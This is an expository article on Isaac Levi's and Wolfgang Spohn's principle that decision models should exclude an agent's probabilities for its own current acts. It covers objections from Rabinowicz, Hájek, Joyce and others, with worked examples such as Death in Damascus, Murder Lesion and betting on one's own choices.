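# Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn on excluding act probabilities from decision models

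## What Spohn's principle says and which decision models it rejects

Decision theory is the study of how an agent chooses, or ought to choose, among acts whose results are uncertain. A subjective probability measures how strongly someone believes something, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a utility measures how much they want it. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible consequences, each weighted by how probable the agent thinks it is if they do the act. On the standard view, a rational agent picks an act with the highest expected utility.

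Suppose Anna can take the train or drive to a meeting. She thinks she has a 0.9 chance of arriving on time if she takes the train and a 0.2 chance if she drives. If arriving on time has a utility of 100 for her and arriving late has a utility of 0, taking the train has an expected utility of 90 and driving has one of 20. A model of her choice contains the two acts, the two consequences, their utilities, and the probability of each consequence given each act. Should it also contain her own probability, say 0.7, that she will take the train?

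The 0.9 is a conditional probability, P(on time given train), which Anna uses to predict the result of taking the train. The 70% is P(train), her forecast of her own choice. It is an example of an act probability, which is an agent's own unconditional probability that they will perform an act they are now deciding whether to perform.

In *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model* (1977), the German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn wrote that an adequate quantitative decision model "must not explicitly or implicitly contain any subjective probabilities for ...". He exempted only trivial conditional probabilities, such as the probability 1 of an act given itself, or the probability 0 of an act given another that excludes it. These follow from the probability calculus and do not predict what the agent will do. The American philosopher Isaac Levi later defended a similar thesis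 under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction", and writers on the subject now usually cite the two men together.

Spohn thought that almost every decision theorist already complied with the principle and found it too obvious to mention. He still gave two arguments for it, one from the use of probabilities in choosing and one from betting, and then used it to test four well-known theories.

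Spohn qualifies the principle by saying that an act need only be under the agent's complete control relative to the model. Walking from here to there is not under anyone's complete control in an absolute sense, since something may get in the way, but a model that ignores obstacles can still treat the walk as a single act. If a model contains every step, the steps are the acts and the walk is not, because the walker could have probabilities for completing the walk given various sequences of steps.

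Ledwig, in *The Rationality of Probabilities for Actions in Decision Theory*, complained that Spohn never justifies this idealisation. Her example is a marksman aiming at a moving target a hundred metres away. Even in perfect light and with perfect concentration, a hit is only probable. That seems right, but Spohn can model the case by treating firing as the act and hitting the bullseye as a consequence. The uncertainty is then expressed by P(hit given fire), which the principle permits.

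In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz distinguished a weak thesis from a strong one. On the weak thesis, a deliberating agent is not certain which of their options they will or will not choose, so no option has probability 0 or 1. On the strong thesis, the agent assigns no probabilities to their current options at all. Anna's 70% is compatible with the weak thesis but violates the strong one. Many have accepted the weak thesis, including Levi and Richard Jeffrey, whose own decision theory assigns probabilities to acts. Few have accepted the strong thesis, and Rabinowicz names Spohn and Levi as its foremost defenders.

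That label needs a qualification in Spohn's case, because his principle is about what a model may contain, whereas the strong thesis is about what an agent believes. Spohn (1977) leaves open whether act probabilities exist. In *Grundlagen der Entscheidungstheorie* (1978), the book version of his Munich dissertation, he even grants that people theorise about their own acts, including acts up for immediate decision, since someone who has just resolved to do something will also believe that they will do it. But he denies that this theorising belongs in a model of the choice.

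### Events that depend on the act

Spohn drew one consequence straight away. If a model may not contain act probabilities, it may not contain unconditional probabilities for act-dependent events either, that is, for events whose probability differs according to which act the agent performs. Let H be Anna's taking the train, not-H her driving, and A her arriving on time. By the probability calculus,

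P(A) = P(A given H) × P(H) + P(A given not-H) × [1 − P(H)].

Solving for P(H) gives

P(H) = [P(A) − P(A given not-H)] / [P(A given H) − P(A given not-H)].

The division is possible whenever the two conditional probabilities differ, which is what act-dependence means. Anna's are 0.9 and 0.2. Suppose someone adds to the model that her overall probability of arriving on time is 0.55. Then P(H) = (0.55 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.35 / 0.7 = 0.5. The model now contains a probability for taking the train, although nobody wrote one down, and this is the sort of case that the word "implicitly" covers. The 0.9 and the 0.2 are acceptable on their own, since they allow P(A) to lie anywhere between 0.2 and 0.9 and P(H) anywhere between 0 and 1. So anyone who puts an unconditional probability for an event into a model is assuming that the agent takes that event to be probabilistically independent of her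 acts.

Probabilities of acts conditional on outcomes can also introduce unconditional act probabilities into a model. Rabinowicz points out that the probabilities of A given H and given not-H, together with those of H given A and given not-A, yield two equations in two unknowns and so determine P(H). Suppose that Anna, on learning that she had been punctual, would be 9/11 confident that she had taken the train, and on learning that she had been late, 1/9 confident. The only value of P(H) that fits is again 0.5. Spohn's wording excludes these conditional probabilities, because it exempts only trivial ones for acts. The strong thesis as Rabinowicz states it is more permissive, since it concerns only unconditional probabilities.

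### Savage and Fishburn

Under all four theories Spohn tested, an agent should maximise expected utility. The theories differ in what they assign probabilities and utilities to. He compared them purely as quantitative models and left aside the question of how to derive the numbers from an agent's preferences, which occupied most theorists at the time.

Leonard Savage's theory, from *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), was the most widely used. Savage begins with a set of possible states of the world and a set of consequences, and represents an act f as a function that takes each state w to the consequence f(w). One probability function P covers the states and one utility function V covers the consequences. With finitely many states the expected utility of an act is

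U(f) = sum over all states w of P(w) × V(f(w)).

The model assigns probabilities only to states and events made up of states, and the agent's acts do not influence these. It therefore complies with Spohn's principle.

Spohn found it restrictive in two ways. First, utilities attach only to consequences, so the state of the world cannot change what a consequence is worth, even though a cold drink is worth more on a hot day. A modeller can include the weather in the consequence, but then it appears in the model twice. The second restriction, which concerns beliefs, is more severe. A single probability function over states has to generate the agent's expectations for every act. In Anna's case, the modeller has to find states that determine when she would arrive by train and when she would arrive by car, and that do not depend on which she takes. Spohn thought this was difficult if not impossible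 in many simple situations.

Peter Fishburn, in *Decision and Value Theory* (1964), got rid of both restrictions by dropping the states as a separate ingredient. Each act f has its own probability function P_f over consequences, and

U(f) = sum over all consequences c of P_f(c) × V(c).

For Anna, Fishburn's model has one probability function for the train (0.9 and 0.1) and another for the car (0.2 and 0.8). It assigns no probability to the acts themselves, explicitly or implicitly. The model takes P_f as basic instead of defining it as a ratio with P(f) in the denominator. Fishburn's model can represent anything that Savage's can. Each pair of a state w and a consequence c is treated as a new consequence, which has probability P(w) under act f if f(w) = c, and 0 otherwise. Spohn judged Fishburn's model the most natural and satisfactory of the four.

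Fishburn had shown, however, that the translation also works in reverse if the "states" are all the ways of assigning a consequence to each act. Anna then has four states. One way to assign them probabilities is to multiply her conditional probabilities, which gives 0.72 for "on time by train, late by car", 0.18 for "on time either way", 0.02 for "late by train, on time by car" and 0.08 for "late either way". These reproduce her 0.9 and 0.2. But each state is a conjunction of subjunctive conditionals, such as "if she took the train she would be on time, and if she drove she would be late", and Spohn did not want to rely on such sentences, or on probabilities for them, unless the standard means failed. He concedes in the book that Fishburn's model is no real generalisation for someone who is willing to use them. His ranking of Fishburn above Savage therefore depends on his view of conditionals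 as well as on the formalism.

Fishburn's model also has a practical drawback. Deriving one utility function and one probability function from an agent's preferences is already hard, and deriving a whole family of probability functions seemed hopeless to Spohn unless one brought in objective probabilities. He did not count this against the model, because he regarded the quantitative model as fundamental and measurement as part of testing it.

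### Jeffrey

Richard Jeffrey disliked Savage's separation of the things we have beliefs about from the things we have desires about. We can both expect rain tomorrow and want it. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965) he accordingly put acts, states and consequences into one collection of propositions, and gave every proposition in it a probability and (the impossible proposition aside) a utility. The utilities have to obey an averaging rule. For two incompatible propositions B and C that are not both of probability 0,

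U(B or C) = [P(B) × U(B) + P(C) × U(C)] / [P(B) + P(C)].

Since acts are among the propositions, they have probabilities, and the model fails Spohn's test outright.

Spohn added two examples of what goes wrong. In one, a diner who prefers ice cream to fruit for dessert does not mind whether the menu offers "ice cream" or "ice cream or fruit", because the diner gets to choose. But under the averaging rule, "ice cream or fruit" must generally be worth less than ice cream. Averaging would be right if the restaurant rolled a die to decide who got what. When the diner decides, the value of the disjunction is better given by the value of its best member. This is the stronger of the two examples because it shows act probabilities affecting the model's utilities where they should not.

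In the other example, an agent must choose between an act worth 20 and one worth −10, and the certain proposition is worth 0. The rule then gives 20p − 10(1 − p) = 0, so p, the probability of the better act, is 1/3, and the worse act has probability 2/3. Spohn found this unacceptable because anyone who insists on act probabilities ought at least to make better acts more probable. A defender of Jeffrey could reply that the theory permits agents to expect that they will choose the worse act, as people sometimes do.

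Spohn would repair the model by deleting the act probabilities and the unconditional probabilities of act-dependent events. The resulting model differs from Fishburn's only in minor points. For instance, it can give an act a value apart from its consequences without listing the act twice.

### Luce and Krantz, and the title of the paper

R. Duncan Luce and David Krantz wanted, like Fishburn, to let acts influence what happens. In a paper of 1971 they kept Savage's states and changed the representation of acts. If I take the plane, I cannot have a car crash on the way, so the act of flying should have consequences only in states that are compatible with flying. They therefore represented an act as a function f_A whose domain is some event A and not the whole set of states, and they called such functions "conditional decisions". In the simplest version of the theory,

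U(f_A) = sum over the states w in A of P(w given A) × V(f_A(w)).

According to Spohn, the states compatible with an act are exactly those in which the agent performs it. So the event A amounts to the performance of f_A, and P(A), which the theory requires to be above 0, is a hidden act probability. In Anna's case, A would be the set of states in which she takes the train. Spohn noted that he did not need to identify A with the performance of the act. If acts influence which states obtain, then some events in the model are act-dependent. The model gives these events unconditional probabilities, from which the formula of the previous pages yields act probabilities.

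Spohn could not discard the conditional decisions, because Luce and Krantz need many of them to derive probabilities and utilities from preferences, so he reinterpreted them. Only a function defined on all states stands for an act that is actually open to the agent. A function f_A with a smaller domain stands for the same act on the hypothesis that the agent has learned that A is true. On this reading, Luce and Krantz ask people hypothetical questions, such as whether they would prefer one act if they knew A or another if they knew B. The theory is then consistent with Spohn's principle, but it loses the advantage Luce and Krantz wanted, because the events are now independent of the acts, as they are in Savage's theory.

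Luce and Krantz had set out to improve Savage's treatment of probability, but they improved his treatment of utility instead, and this is the generalisation the paper's title refers to. Their full theory starts from expected utilities for conditional decisions, rather than from a utility function for consequences, and requires only that these expected utilities obey an averaging condition similar to Jeffrey's. Spohn proved that, given a fairly weak technical assumption, any such expected utility is the expectation of a function V(w, c) defined on pairs of a state and a consequence. The cold drink can then have one utility on a hot day and another on a cold one, a dependence that Savage's theory in effect leaves out. Spohn still preferred Fishburn's model because it is equally general about utilities and more general about probabilities.

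### Acts the agent will choose later

Spohn did not accept that people's forecasts about their own conduct express genuine probabilities for acts. His example is "It's very unlikely that I shall wear my shorts outdoors next winter". According to Spohn, the speaker finds it unlikely that he will get into a situation in which wearing shorts would be the best thing to do, for instance because the temperature rises above 20 degrees or someone offers him 1,000 marks for it. Spohn added that such remarks concern only acts that the speaker does not yet have to decide on, so this one is out of place once the question is whether to put the shorts on now.

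In 1978 Spohn applied the principle to whatever a model marks as an act, which means every act still open to the agent, as opposed to past acts and those of other people. This wording isn't limited to acts open now, so in a model of several successive choices the principle covers the later ones too. But in the same book he says it would be perverse to forbid people beliefs about their future acts. He imagines a man deciding at one o'clock on a July day whether to go to the open-air pool. The man has views about the whole day, including his own acts, and his being at the pool at two would be good evidence that the weather was fine at noon. Spohn puts all these views into one probability function, Q. The decision model takes from Q only how events depend on acts performed at the same time or earlier. It leaves out the inference from his being at the pool at two to the weather at noon, because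 that inference doesn't help him decide whether to go.

Levi excluded probabilities only for the choice an agent is making now. In a two-stage problem, as Rabinowicz quotes him, an agent at the first stage "might very well assign credal probabilities" to what they will choose at the second, because the later options are not yet available. They can treat their own later choices as they treat the choices of others. But if the probability of a later choice depends on the present one, the formula for act-dependent events allows only probabilities conditional on the present options. For example, if Anna is more likely to go out for dinner after the meeting when she has come by train, she can have a probability for dinner given the train and another for dinner given the car, but no unconditional one while she is still deciding how to travel.

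A small game from Rabinowicz shows why the narrower scope matters. The first player can stop, which gives both players 9, or pass the move to the second player. The second player can stop, which gives both 0, or pass the move back. The first player then chooses between 0 for both and 10 for both. Passing at the start is sensible only for a first player who expects to choose the 10 at the end. A player with no view about their own last move might well take the 9. If the principle barred all predictions of one's own later choices, it would block ordinary planning.

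Rabinowicz also reports that Spohn changed his mind. *Strategic Rationality* (Spohn 1999) allows an agent planning a sequence of choices to have probabilities for future acts, though not for the present one. Spohn describes the change as smaller, saying he had never objected to beliefs about conduct that is not under present deliberation. The reasoning is the same as in the shorts example. The agent has probabilities for the decision situations they may face, knows which act would be best in each, and derives probabilities for the later acts from these. This gives no probability for the act to be chosen now, except that once deliberation is over the agent may trivially add that the best option has probability 1.

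Ledwig (2005) makes the fullest case for the narrow scope in *The no probabilities for acts-principle*. "Future acts" can mean acts that the agent can perform now and that extend into the future, or acts that the agent can perform only later. She argues that the principle concerns the first kind. Van der Hoek (2006), who reprinted her paper in *Uncertainty, Rationality, and Agency*, summarises it in the same terms. Spohn's remark that the forecast about shorts is out of place once the decision is due fits her reading well.

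Spohn rewords the forecast "I shall probably not wear shorts next winter" as a claim about whether wearing shorts will be best. Ledwig objects that the two sentences are not equivalent, because a weak-willed speaker may leave the shorts in the drawer on a winter day when wearing them would be best. Even if some people always do what they think best, others do not. Her other example, running 100 metres in seven seconds, is less telling. Running that fast may well be best for an athlete at the Olympic Games, but it is beyond anyone's control, so by Spohn's own proviso it is not an act. The first example is enough to refute the rewording. But if Spohn's principle is only about acts performable now, he does not need the rewording, and the forecast can be an ordinary probability for an act.

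## The argument that act probabilities have no use in choosing

Anna's expected utilities, 90 for the train and 20 for driving, do not depend on her probability of taking the train. She should take the train whether that probability is 0.7 or 0.1. Spohn's first argument for his principle starts from the same point, that agents choose the act they like most, "be its probability as it may".

If act probabilities make no difference to what Anna prefers or chooses, nobody could work out from her preferences or choices what they are. She would behave the same whether her probability for an act were 0.7 or 0.1. According to Spohn, the purpose of a decision model is to capture only the beliefs and desires that show up in choices and preferences. So the model should contain no act probabilities, "if they exist at all".

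The argument depends heavily on its premise about the purpose of models, and someone who wants a model to record everything the agent believes about the situation has no reason to accept that premise. The premise also limits the argument to a conclusion about models. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, quotes a parallel from the philosopher Edward Elliott. In Savage's theory, utilities for events play no part in choosing either, because the agent can't affect which event occurs, yet people clearly care which events occur. This is a good objection to anyone who infers that agents have no act probabilities, but it doesn't affect Spohn's conclusion about models.

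### Levi's version

Rabinowicz had read Levi and Spohn as holding that an agent cannot have act probabilities without contradiction or incoherence. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) replied that he did not hold this view and did not think Spohn did either. He said agents could assign probabilities to their options while deliberating, but these would be "a useless epiphenomenon", a by-product with no influence on the deliberation. For Levi, probabilities are used to weight outcomes when the agent calculates expected values. He rules out this use for act probabilities for reasons based on betting, which both men connect to probability, and he sees no other use for them. He credits Spohn with the insight that this lack of use counts against having them.

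Levi answers the objection that a probability can be worth having even if it doesn't help in choosing what to do, as with an astronomer's probabilities about the early universe. He thinks that a change of mind in theoretical inquiry is itself a kind of choice, which the inquirer justifies by showing that it is the best option, or at least an admissible one, given the goals of the inquiry. On this view, probability has the same function in theory as in practice, so a probability that cannot help to evaluate options is no use in either. Levi says that Spohn does not share this view.

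Much of the disagreement is about what a probability is. Rabinowicz regards it as basically a measure of strength of belief, and Hájek thinks its primary role is to codify uncertainty. Anna is uncertain what she will do, so on their view it is natural for her to have a probability for it. Levi denies that probability is a useful measure of strength of belief, and reports that Spohn agrees with him. Both prefer to measure it non-probabilistically. If they are right, Anna could be fairly convinced that she will take the train without having a probability for it. Readers who reject this view of probability will find Levi's version of the argument much less persuasive than Spohn's, which doesn't depend on it.

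Spohn concludes only that decision models should exclude act probabilities. This follows if act probabilities are useless for choosing and models should contain only what is useful for choosing. Levi's conclusion is about what probabilities an agent should hold, and it requires another premise, because people hold many useless beliefs without being at fault.

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, explains why a model should leave out even an agent's belief that she will do what she has just decided to do. He calls this a "derivative belief", one that follows from the intention and plays no part in forming it. His later models of Newcomb's problem do contain act probabilities, but he keeps them out of the part that determines the choice. His account, in which the intention comes before the belief, fits someone who has just made up their mind. It fits less well if Anna knows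 that she took the train to seven of her last ten meetings, because she can then forecast her choice before she has any intention.

### Whether useless probabilities do any harm

Suppose that Anna made this forecast last week and starts to deliberate this morning. She still has the evidence and remembers how she got from it to 0.7, and starting to deliberate has told her nothing that undermines the forecast. The first of Rabinowicz's three answers to the no-use argument is that she has no reason to give the number up. Even if the probability is useless, he says, Spohn would have to show that it does harm. Hájek adds that Anna's probability would have to vanish when she began deliberating and reappear when she finished. Neither change would follow the standard rule for revising probabilities, which replaces a proposition's old probability with its old probability given the new evidence.

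A defender could say that Anna keeps her forecast but cannot use it while choosing. Rabinowicz considers a version of this in which one part of the mind estimates probabilities, another makes choices, and some estimates are hidden from the second part. He grants that this would explain how the probability becomes unavailable, but he sees no need to hide it if it is harmless. He also reports the philosopher Howard Sobel's remark that if someone interrupted our deliberation to ask what we would do, we would find that we already had an opinion, and that it is hard to believe the question created it.

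This answer seems right but limited. It counts against Levi's claim that agents should not have act probabilities, unless his betting argument shows that having them is harmful. It doesn't affect Spohn's principle, because a model can leave out an opinion that the agent keeps.

Rabinowicz's second answer is that act probabilities may save effort. If an option looks unattractive and I think I am very unlikely to choose it, I can reasonably spend less time thinking about it. In private correspondence that Rabinowicz quotes, Spohn replied that this argument treats decision theory as a theory of the process of deliberating. He thought decision theory entirely inadequate for that task and knew of no adequate theory.

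The reply works against the second answer. Before choosing among the options, the agent decides how long to think about each one, and a theorist can treat this as an earlier decision with its own model. The choice among the options is then a later act, and both Levi and the later Spohn let agents have probabilities for later acts.

### Death in Damascus

The third answer is that act probabilities explain why some choices are unstable. Rabinowicz's example is Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced in 1978. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, gives a version with numbers. Tereza meets Death in Damascus, and he tells her he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death will be wherever he has predicted she will be, and he is a reliable predictor. Survival is worth 10 to her, and fleeing subtracts 1. So staying is worth 0 if Death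 is in Damascus and 10 if he is in Aleppo. Fleeing is worth 9 if he is in Damascus and −1 if he is in Aleppo.

Causal decision theories rate an act by what it can be expected to bring about, not by what it indicates. Tereza's act has no effect on where Death goes, so these theories use her unconditional probability, q, that he will be in Aleppo. Staying is worth 10q and fleeing is worth 9(1 − q) − q = 9 − 10q. Fleeing is better if q is below 0.45, and staying is better if q is above 0.45.

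But q depends on what Tereza expects to do. Suppose she thinks Death's predictions are 99% reliable whichever city she picks. If she gives herself a 0.2 probability of fleeing, then q = 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.206. Fleeing is worth 6.94 and staying 2.06, so she starts to lean towards fleeing. If that raises her probability of fleeing to 0.8, q rises to 0.794. Now staying is worth 7.94 and fleeing 1.06, so she leans back towards staying.

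Spohn's reply also applies to this answer. A decision model describes the agent at one moment, and a value for q at that moment is enough to rank the two acts. Tereza's wavering is a sequence of such moments, and Spohn never claimed to have a theory of the sequence. His reply doesn't settle which value of q she should act on.

### Murder Lesion

Andy Egan's Murder Lesion case (2007) makes this question hard to avoid. Egan offered it as a counterexample to causal decision theory. Joyce (2009) defends the theory in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, using the following numbers. An assassin is aiming a gun at King Alfred. Killing him would bring about a golden age, worth 10. Shooting and missing would lead to torture, worth −10, and refraining is worth 0. In the assassin's population, 30% of people have a brain lesion that makes their hands tremble,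 so they would miss. The lesion also tends to give people the nerve to kill. 70% of people with the lesion shoot, compared with 10% of people without it.

At first, P(lesion) = 0.3, so shooting is worth 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 10 = 4, while refraining is worth 0. The assassin's probability of shooting is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.28. But the probability of the lesion given shooting is 0.21 / 0.28 = 0.75, which would make shooting worth −5. Egan held that causal decision theory requires the assassin to shoot, but that only refraining is rational.

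Joyce rejects both claims. He agrees that 4 is the right value for shooting given the assassin's initial beliefs. But he thinks agents should act on such values only once their beliefs reflect all the available evidence about what their acts would cause. The assassin has not yet considered that they now prefer to shoot, which is evidence that they will, and therefore that they have the lesion. Joyce also requires the values to be consistent with the agent being confident that they will choose an act that maximises expected utility. The initial values fail this test too, because shooting looks good only while the assassin thinks it unlikely.

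To find where the revisions end, Joyce holds the 70% and the 10% fixed and calls this "constrained" updating. Then

P(shoot) = 0.1 + 0.6 × P(lesion), and the value of shooting = 10 − 20 × P(lesion).

If the assassin's probability of shooting rises to 0.34, P(lesion) must be 0.4 and shooting is worth 2. If it rises to 0.46, P(lesion) must be 0.6 and shooting is worth −2. The two acts are equally good only when P(lesion) = 0.5 and P(shoot) = 0.4. Joyce holds that the assassin may then rationally do either, though they lean towards refraining.

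Spohn cannot easily dismiss this as a theory of the process of deliberating, which was his reply to Rabinowicz. Joyce takes his step-by-step model of deliberation from Brian Skyrms, but he calls talk of deliberation "a crutch" and says that only the equilibrium matters. His two conditions apply to the agent's state of mind at the moment of choice, however the agent reached it. An assassin who shoots because of the initial 4 has ignored relevant evidence, and we can see that without a theory of deliberation.

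Spohn could better answer that, in the final state, the value of shooting depends on P(lesion) alone. Joyce also considers "free" updating, in which the assassin instead holds fixed the probability of the lesion given shooting, 0.75, and given refraining, 0.125. The acts are again equally good at P(lesion) = 0.5, but P(shoot) is now 0.6. (Joyce prefers the constrained version for this case, but admits that he has no principled argument against the free one.) So two assassins can differ over how likely they are to shoot and still assign the same values to the acts. A model with P(lesion) = 0.5 and the utilities contains everything needed to compare the acts.

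Such a model has to leave out the correlation between shooting and the lesion. If it contained the 0.75 and the 0.125 as well as the 0.5, the formula for act-dependent events would give P(shoot) = 0.6, so the model would implicitly contain an act probability. Spohn accepts this kind of omission, since in his ordinary models whatever is causally independent of the acts is also probabilistically independent of them. His principle therefore still holds as a rule about models, but nothing in the model explains why the assassin should use 0.5 rather than 0.3.

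Levi's claim that act probabilities are a "useless epiphenomenon" is harder to defend. If an agent's act is evidence about what that act would cause, then the agent's probability of performing it is relevant to how good it is. This does not apply to Anna, because her probably taking the train is no evidence about whether it will be late. For her, and probably for most people most of the time, act probabilities have no use in choosing, but that is because of their situations rather than the nature of choice.

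Joyce makes one concession to the other side. During deliberation, he says, act probabilities are predictions, but in equilibrium they measure how strongly the agent is motivated towards each act. The assassin ends up believing that people with the same motives shoot with probability 0.4, but need not assign that probability to their own shooting. So the final 0.4 may not be the kind of act probability that Spohn and Levi object to, although the predictions that led up to it are.

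### Other uses for act probabilities

Versions of causal decision theory use probabilities for "dependency hypotheses", which specify how outcomes depend causally on the agent's acts. Hájek argues that if these hypotheses are correlated with the acts, an agent without act probabilities cannot have probabilities for the hypotheses either, and so cannot work out what the acts are worth. He also points out that Jeffrey's theory needs act probabilities to define the probability of a state given an act. This second point is weak given his own view that conditional probabilities should be basic rather than defined as ratios.

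He finds further uses for act probabilities in game theory. In a correlated equilibrium, players choose their acts on the basis of a signal, and the usual presentation assumes that each player knows everyone's act probabilities, including their own. Trembling-hand equilibrium allows for a small probability that a player slips and does something unintended. Spohn could accept trembling-hand equilibrium, since a slip is not under the player's control and so is not an act in his sense.

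Skyrms's model of deliberation makes more ambitious use of act probabilities. Agents start with probabilities for their options, raise the probability of any option that is better than their present prospects, and recalculate until nothing changes. Skyrms used this model to derive the various equilibria of game theory from the maximisation of expected utility, which would unify game theory with decision theory. Frank Arntzenius built a decision theory on the same idea, in which to make a "mixed decision" is to end deliberation with certain probabilities for one's acts. Hájek calls these theories existence proofs that act probabilities can play a central role. They refute the claim that no decision theory has a use for act probabilities, but Spohn's principle is meant to rule such theories out, so their existence alone should not persuade him. Murder Lesion is better evidence because it gives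 a reason for wanting act probabilities.

In *Deliberation and prediction*, a reply to Hájek, Vavova takes a middle position. She thinks that agents can rationally have act probabilities, but that these matter to a deliberating agent in a different way from other probabilities. Her main example comes from Berislav Marušić. Someone who has kept 30% of their past exercise resolutions is deciding whether to run a marathon. Someone else, who always keeps such resolutions, has a 30% chance of getting a place in the race by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on each of them running. But the first runner would be wrong to treat giving up as something that might just happen to them, like losing the lottery, because whether they give up is up to them.

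Vavova does not conclude that the first runner should ignore the 30%. Smokers who know how often people fail to quit can arrange support and avoid trying at a stressful time. This is a real use for self-prediction, but Levi and the later Spohn can accept it, because the smokers are deciding now how to quit, and the cigarettes they may be tempted to smoke next month are later acts.

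## The arguments from betting on one's own acts

We can't observe Anna's probability for rain, but we can measure it by offering her bets. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher who gave the first systematic theory of subjective probability in 1926, thought this old method "fundamentally sound" (Liu and Price 2019, *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*). Spohn and Levi both use it to argue against act probabilities.

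Suppose a bet pays 200 if it rains tomorrow, and Anna would buy it for 90 or less and sell it for 90 or more. Her betting rate for rain is 90/200 = 0.45. If her probability for rain is also 0.45, buying the bet for 90 has an expected value of 0.45 × 110 − 0.55 × 90 = 0. Selling it for 90 has the same expected value, so she is willing to do either.

According to Rabinowicz, this method assumes that there is a single price at which Anna would take either side of the bet, and that this price is proportional to the prize. With money this is realistic only for small sums, so he counts prices and prizes in units of utility. The person offering the bet must also have no inside knowledge, or Anna could learn something about the weather from the offer itself.

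### Spohn's argument

Spohn and Levi apply this method to acts that the agent is choosing now. According to Spohn, whether an agent accepts a bet on such an act depends "only on his gain". He gives no numbers, but Rabinowicz reconstructs the argument with an example in which one act is better than another by 4. Suppose Anna is choosing between a concert, worth 10 to her, and a film, worth 6, and someone offers her a bet that she will go to the film. If the bet's price is 10 and its prize is 15, she gains 5 if she wins. Betting and going to the film is then worth 11, more than the concert, so she should take the bet and see the film. If the price is 4 and the prize is 6, she gains only 2. Betting and going to the film is then worth 8, less than the concert, so she should refuse the bet and go to the concert.

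Both bets have the same ratio of price to prize, 2/3. If Anna had a betting rate for going to the film, she would buy both bets at a rate above 2/3 and neither at a rate below it. Bets with very different ratios can also be equally attractive. A bet that costs 1 and pays 6 brings a gain of 5, as does one that costs 95 and pays 100, so she should be willing to take either, though the ratios are 0.17 and 0.95. No rate separates the bets she should take from those she should refuse. Spohn thinks this shows how strange a probability for an act would be, since people generally agree that probabilities show up in readiness to bet.

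### Levi's argument

Levi considers a bet on the better act. Offering Anna a bet on the concert doubles her options, because she can combine either outing with taking or refusing the bet. Suppose the price and the prize are both 5, so she gains nothing by winning.

| | Concert | Film |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bet | 10 + 5 − 5 = 10 | 6 − 5 = 1 |
| Refuse the bet | 10 | 6 |

No option is better for Anna than taking the bet and going to the concert, so she should be willing to pay as much as the full prize for the bet. Her betting rate on going is therefore 1. If her betting rate equals her probability of going, she is certain that she will go.

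Levi combines this result with his own form of the weak thesis, that a deliberating agent should regard every available option as a serious possibility. A serious possibility, in his terms, is anything that the agent's full beliefs do not rule out. His thesis is less demanding than Rabinowicz's version, on which no option has probability 0. Someone choosing among infinitely many equally probable options might give each probability 0 without ruling any out.

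If Anna is certain that she will go to the concert, going to the film is not a serious possibility, and by the weak thesis it is not available to her. In any choice, the same reasoning makes every inadmissible option unavailable. The principles of rational choice would then never rule out anything that an agent could choose. Levi does not regard this as a contradiction, but he calls it "death to any non trivial account of rational choice". He avoids this result by rejecting the act probabilities, and he keeps the weak thesis.

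Spohn finds no betting rate and Levi finds a rate of 1, largely because of the size of the prizes. If the prize is 4 or less, no bet can make the film worth more than the concert. Anna would then pay nothing for a bet on the film and anything up to the full prize for a bet on the concert, and she would sell at the same prices. Her betting rates are therefore 0 for the film and 1 for the concert, as Levi's argument implies.

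With larger prizes, a bet can change where she goes. She would pay up to 5 for the concert bet in the table, but she would also sell it for 4.50, go to the film and end up with 10.50. Levi looks only at the highest price she would pay. If a betting rate requires one price at which she would take either side, she has no betting rate here, even for the better act. Her bets don't reveal an intermediate probability such as 0.7 in either case.

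### Whether the agent will follow through

Rabinowicz objects that Spohn's argument, as he reconstructs it, assumes that Anna is sure she will go to the film if she bets on it. Suppose she pays 10 for a bet with a prize of 15 and then goes to the concert. She is left with 10 − 10 = 0. If r is her probability of going to the film once she has taken the bet, the bet is worth 11r to her, which is more than 10 only if r is above 10/11. With a price of 1 and a prize of 6, going to the concert would leave her with 9, so r only has to be above 1/2. The prize exceeds the price by 5 in both cases, but if she is unsure she will go to the film, whether she should bet also depends on the price.

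Even if going to the film is under her control, meaning that she will go if she decides to, she may doubt that she will decide to. The doubt disappears if she is certain that she will choose rationally. But if she can also work out which act is rational, she is certain which one she will choose, and the weak thesis forbids that. Rabinowicz thinks Spohn cannot have meant to rely on such certainty.

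When Rabinowicz raised the same doubt about Levi's argument, Levi replied that taking the bet and going to the concert is a single option, and that an agent who has an option is sure to carry it out if she chooses it. This reply also helps Spohn, because Anna can compare taking the bet and going to the film, worth 11, with refusing the bet and going to the concert, worth 10, without predicting what she will do. The reply works as long as she makes both decisions together.

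For the case in which Anna decides separately, Rabinowicz gives a version of Spohn's argument that doesn't require certainty. If Anna merely thinks she would probably go to the film after betting on it, an attractive bet raises her probability of going, so her response to the bet can't be used to infer what that probability was before the offer.

Rabinowicz's first worry about this version is that it would also rule out probabilities for later acts, since a bet offered today on next week's film would give Anna a reason to go. Hájek makes a similar complaint about Spohn's original argument, which doesn't mention deliberation. Rabinowicz's solution for later acts is to imagine that Anna will forget the bet as soon as she has made it, so that it cannot influence her next week. Such bets are fictional, but the betting method already relies on idealised bets. The solution doesn't work for present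 acts, because an agent who bets and acts at the same time has no time to forget. Rabinowicz therefore accepts that agents have no betting rates for their present options, but he denies that they lack probabilities for them.

### Betting on an act "on its own"

Levi's table shows that Anna would take a full-price bet together with going to the concert. Rabinowicz objects that her betting rate depends on which bets she would take on their own. He compares her to a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle. The motorist is willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate if there is some doubt about changing lanes. Similarly, Anna should avoid a full-price bet if she might not go to the concert, because the bet can at best break even.

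Levi answers that Anna can consider the bet on its own only if she is not deliberating about where to go. Suppose a friend is choosing for both of them. Anna can then take or refuse the bet, but not choose the outing. She may have a probability of 0.7 for the concert and bet at that rate, and her preference for the concert is irrelevant. Levi has no objection to such probabilities, because there is no deliberation for them to interfere with.

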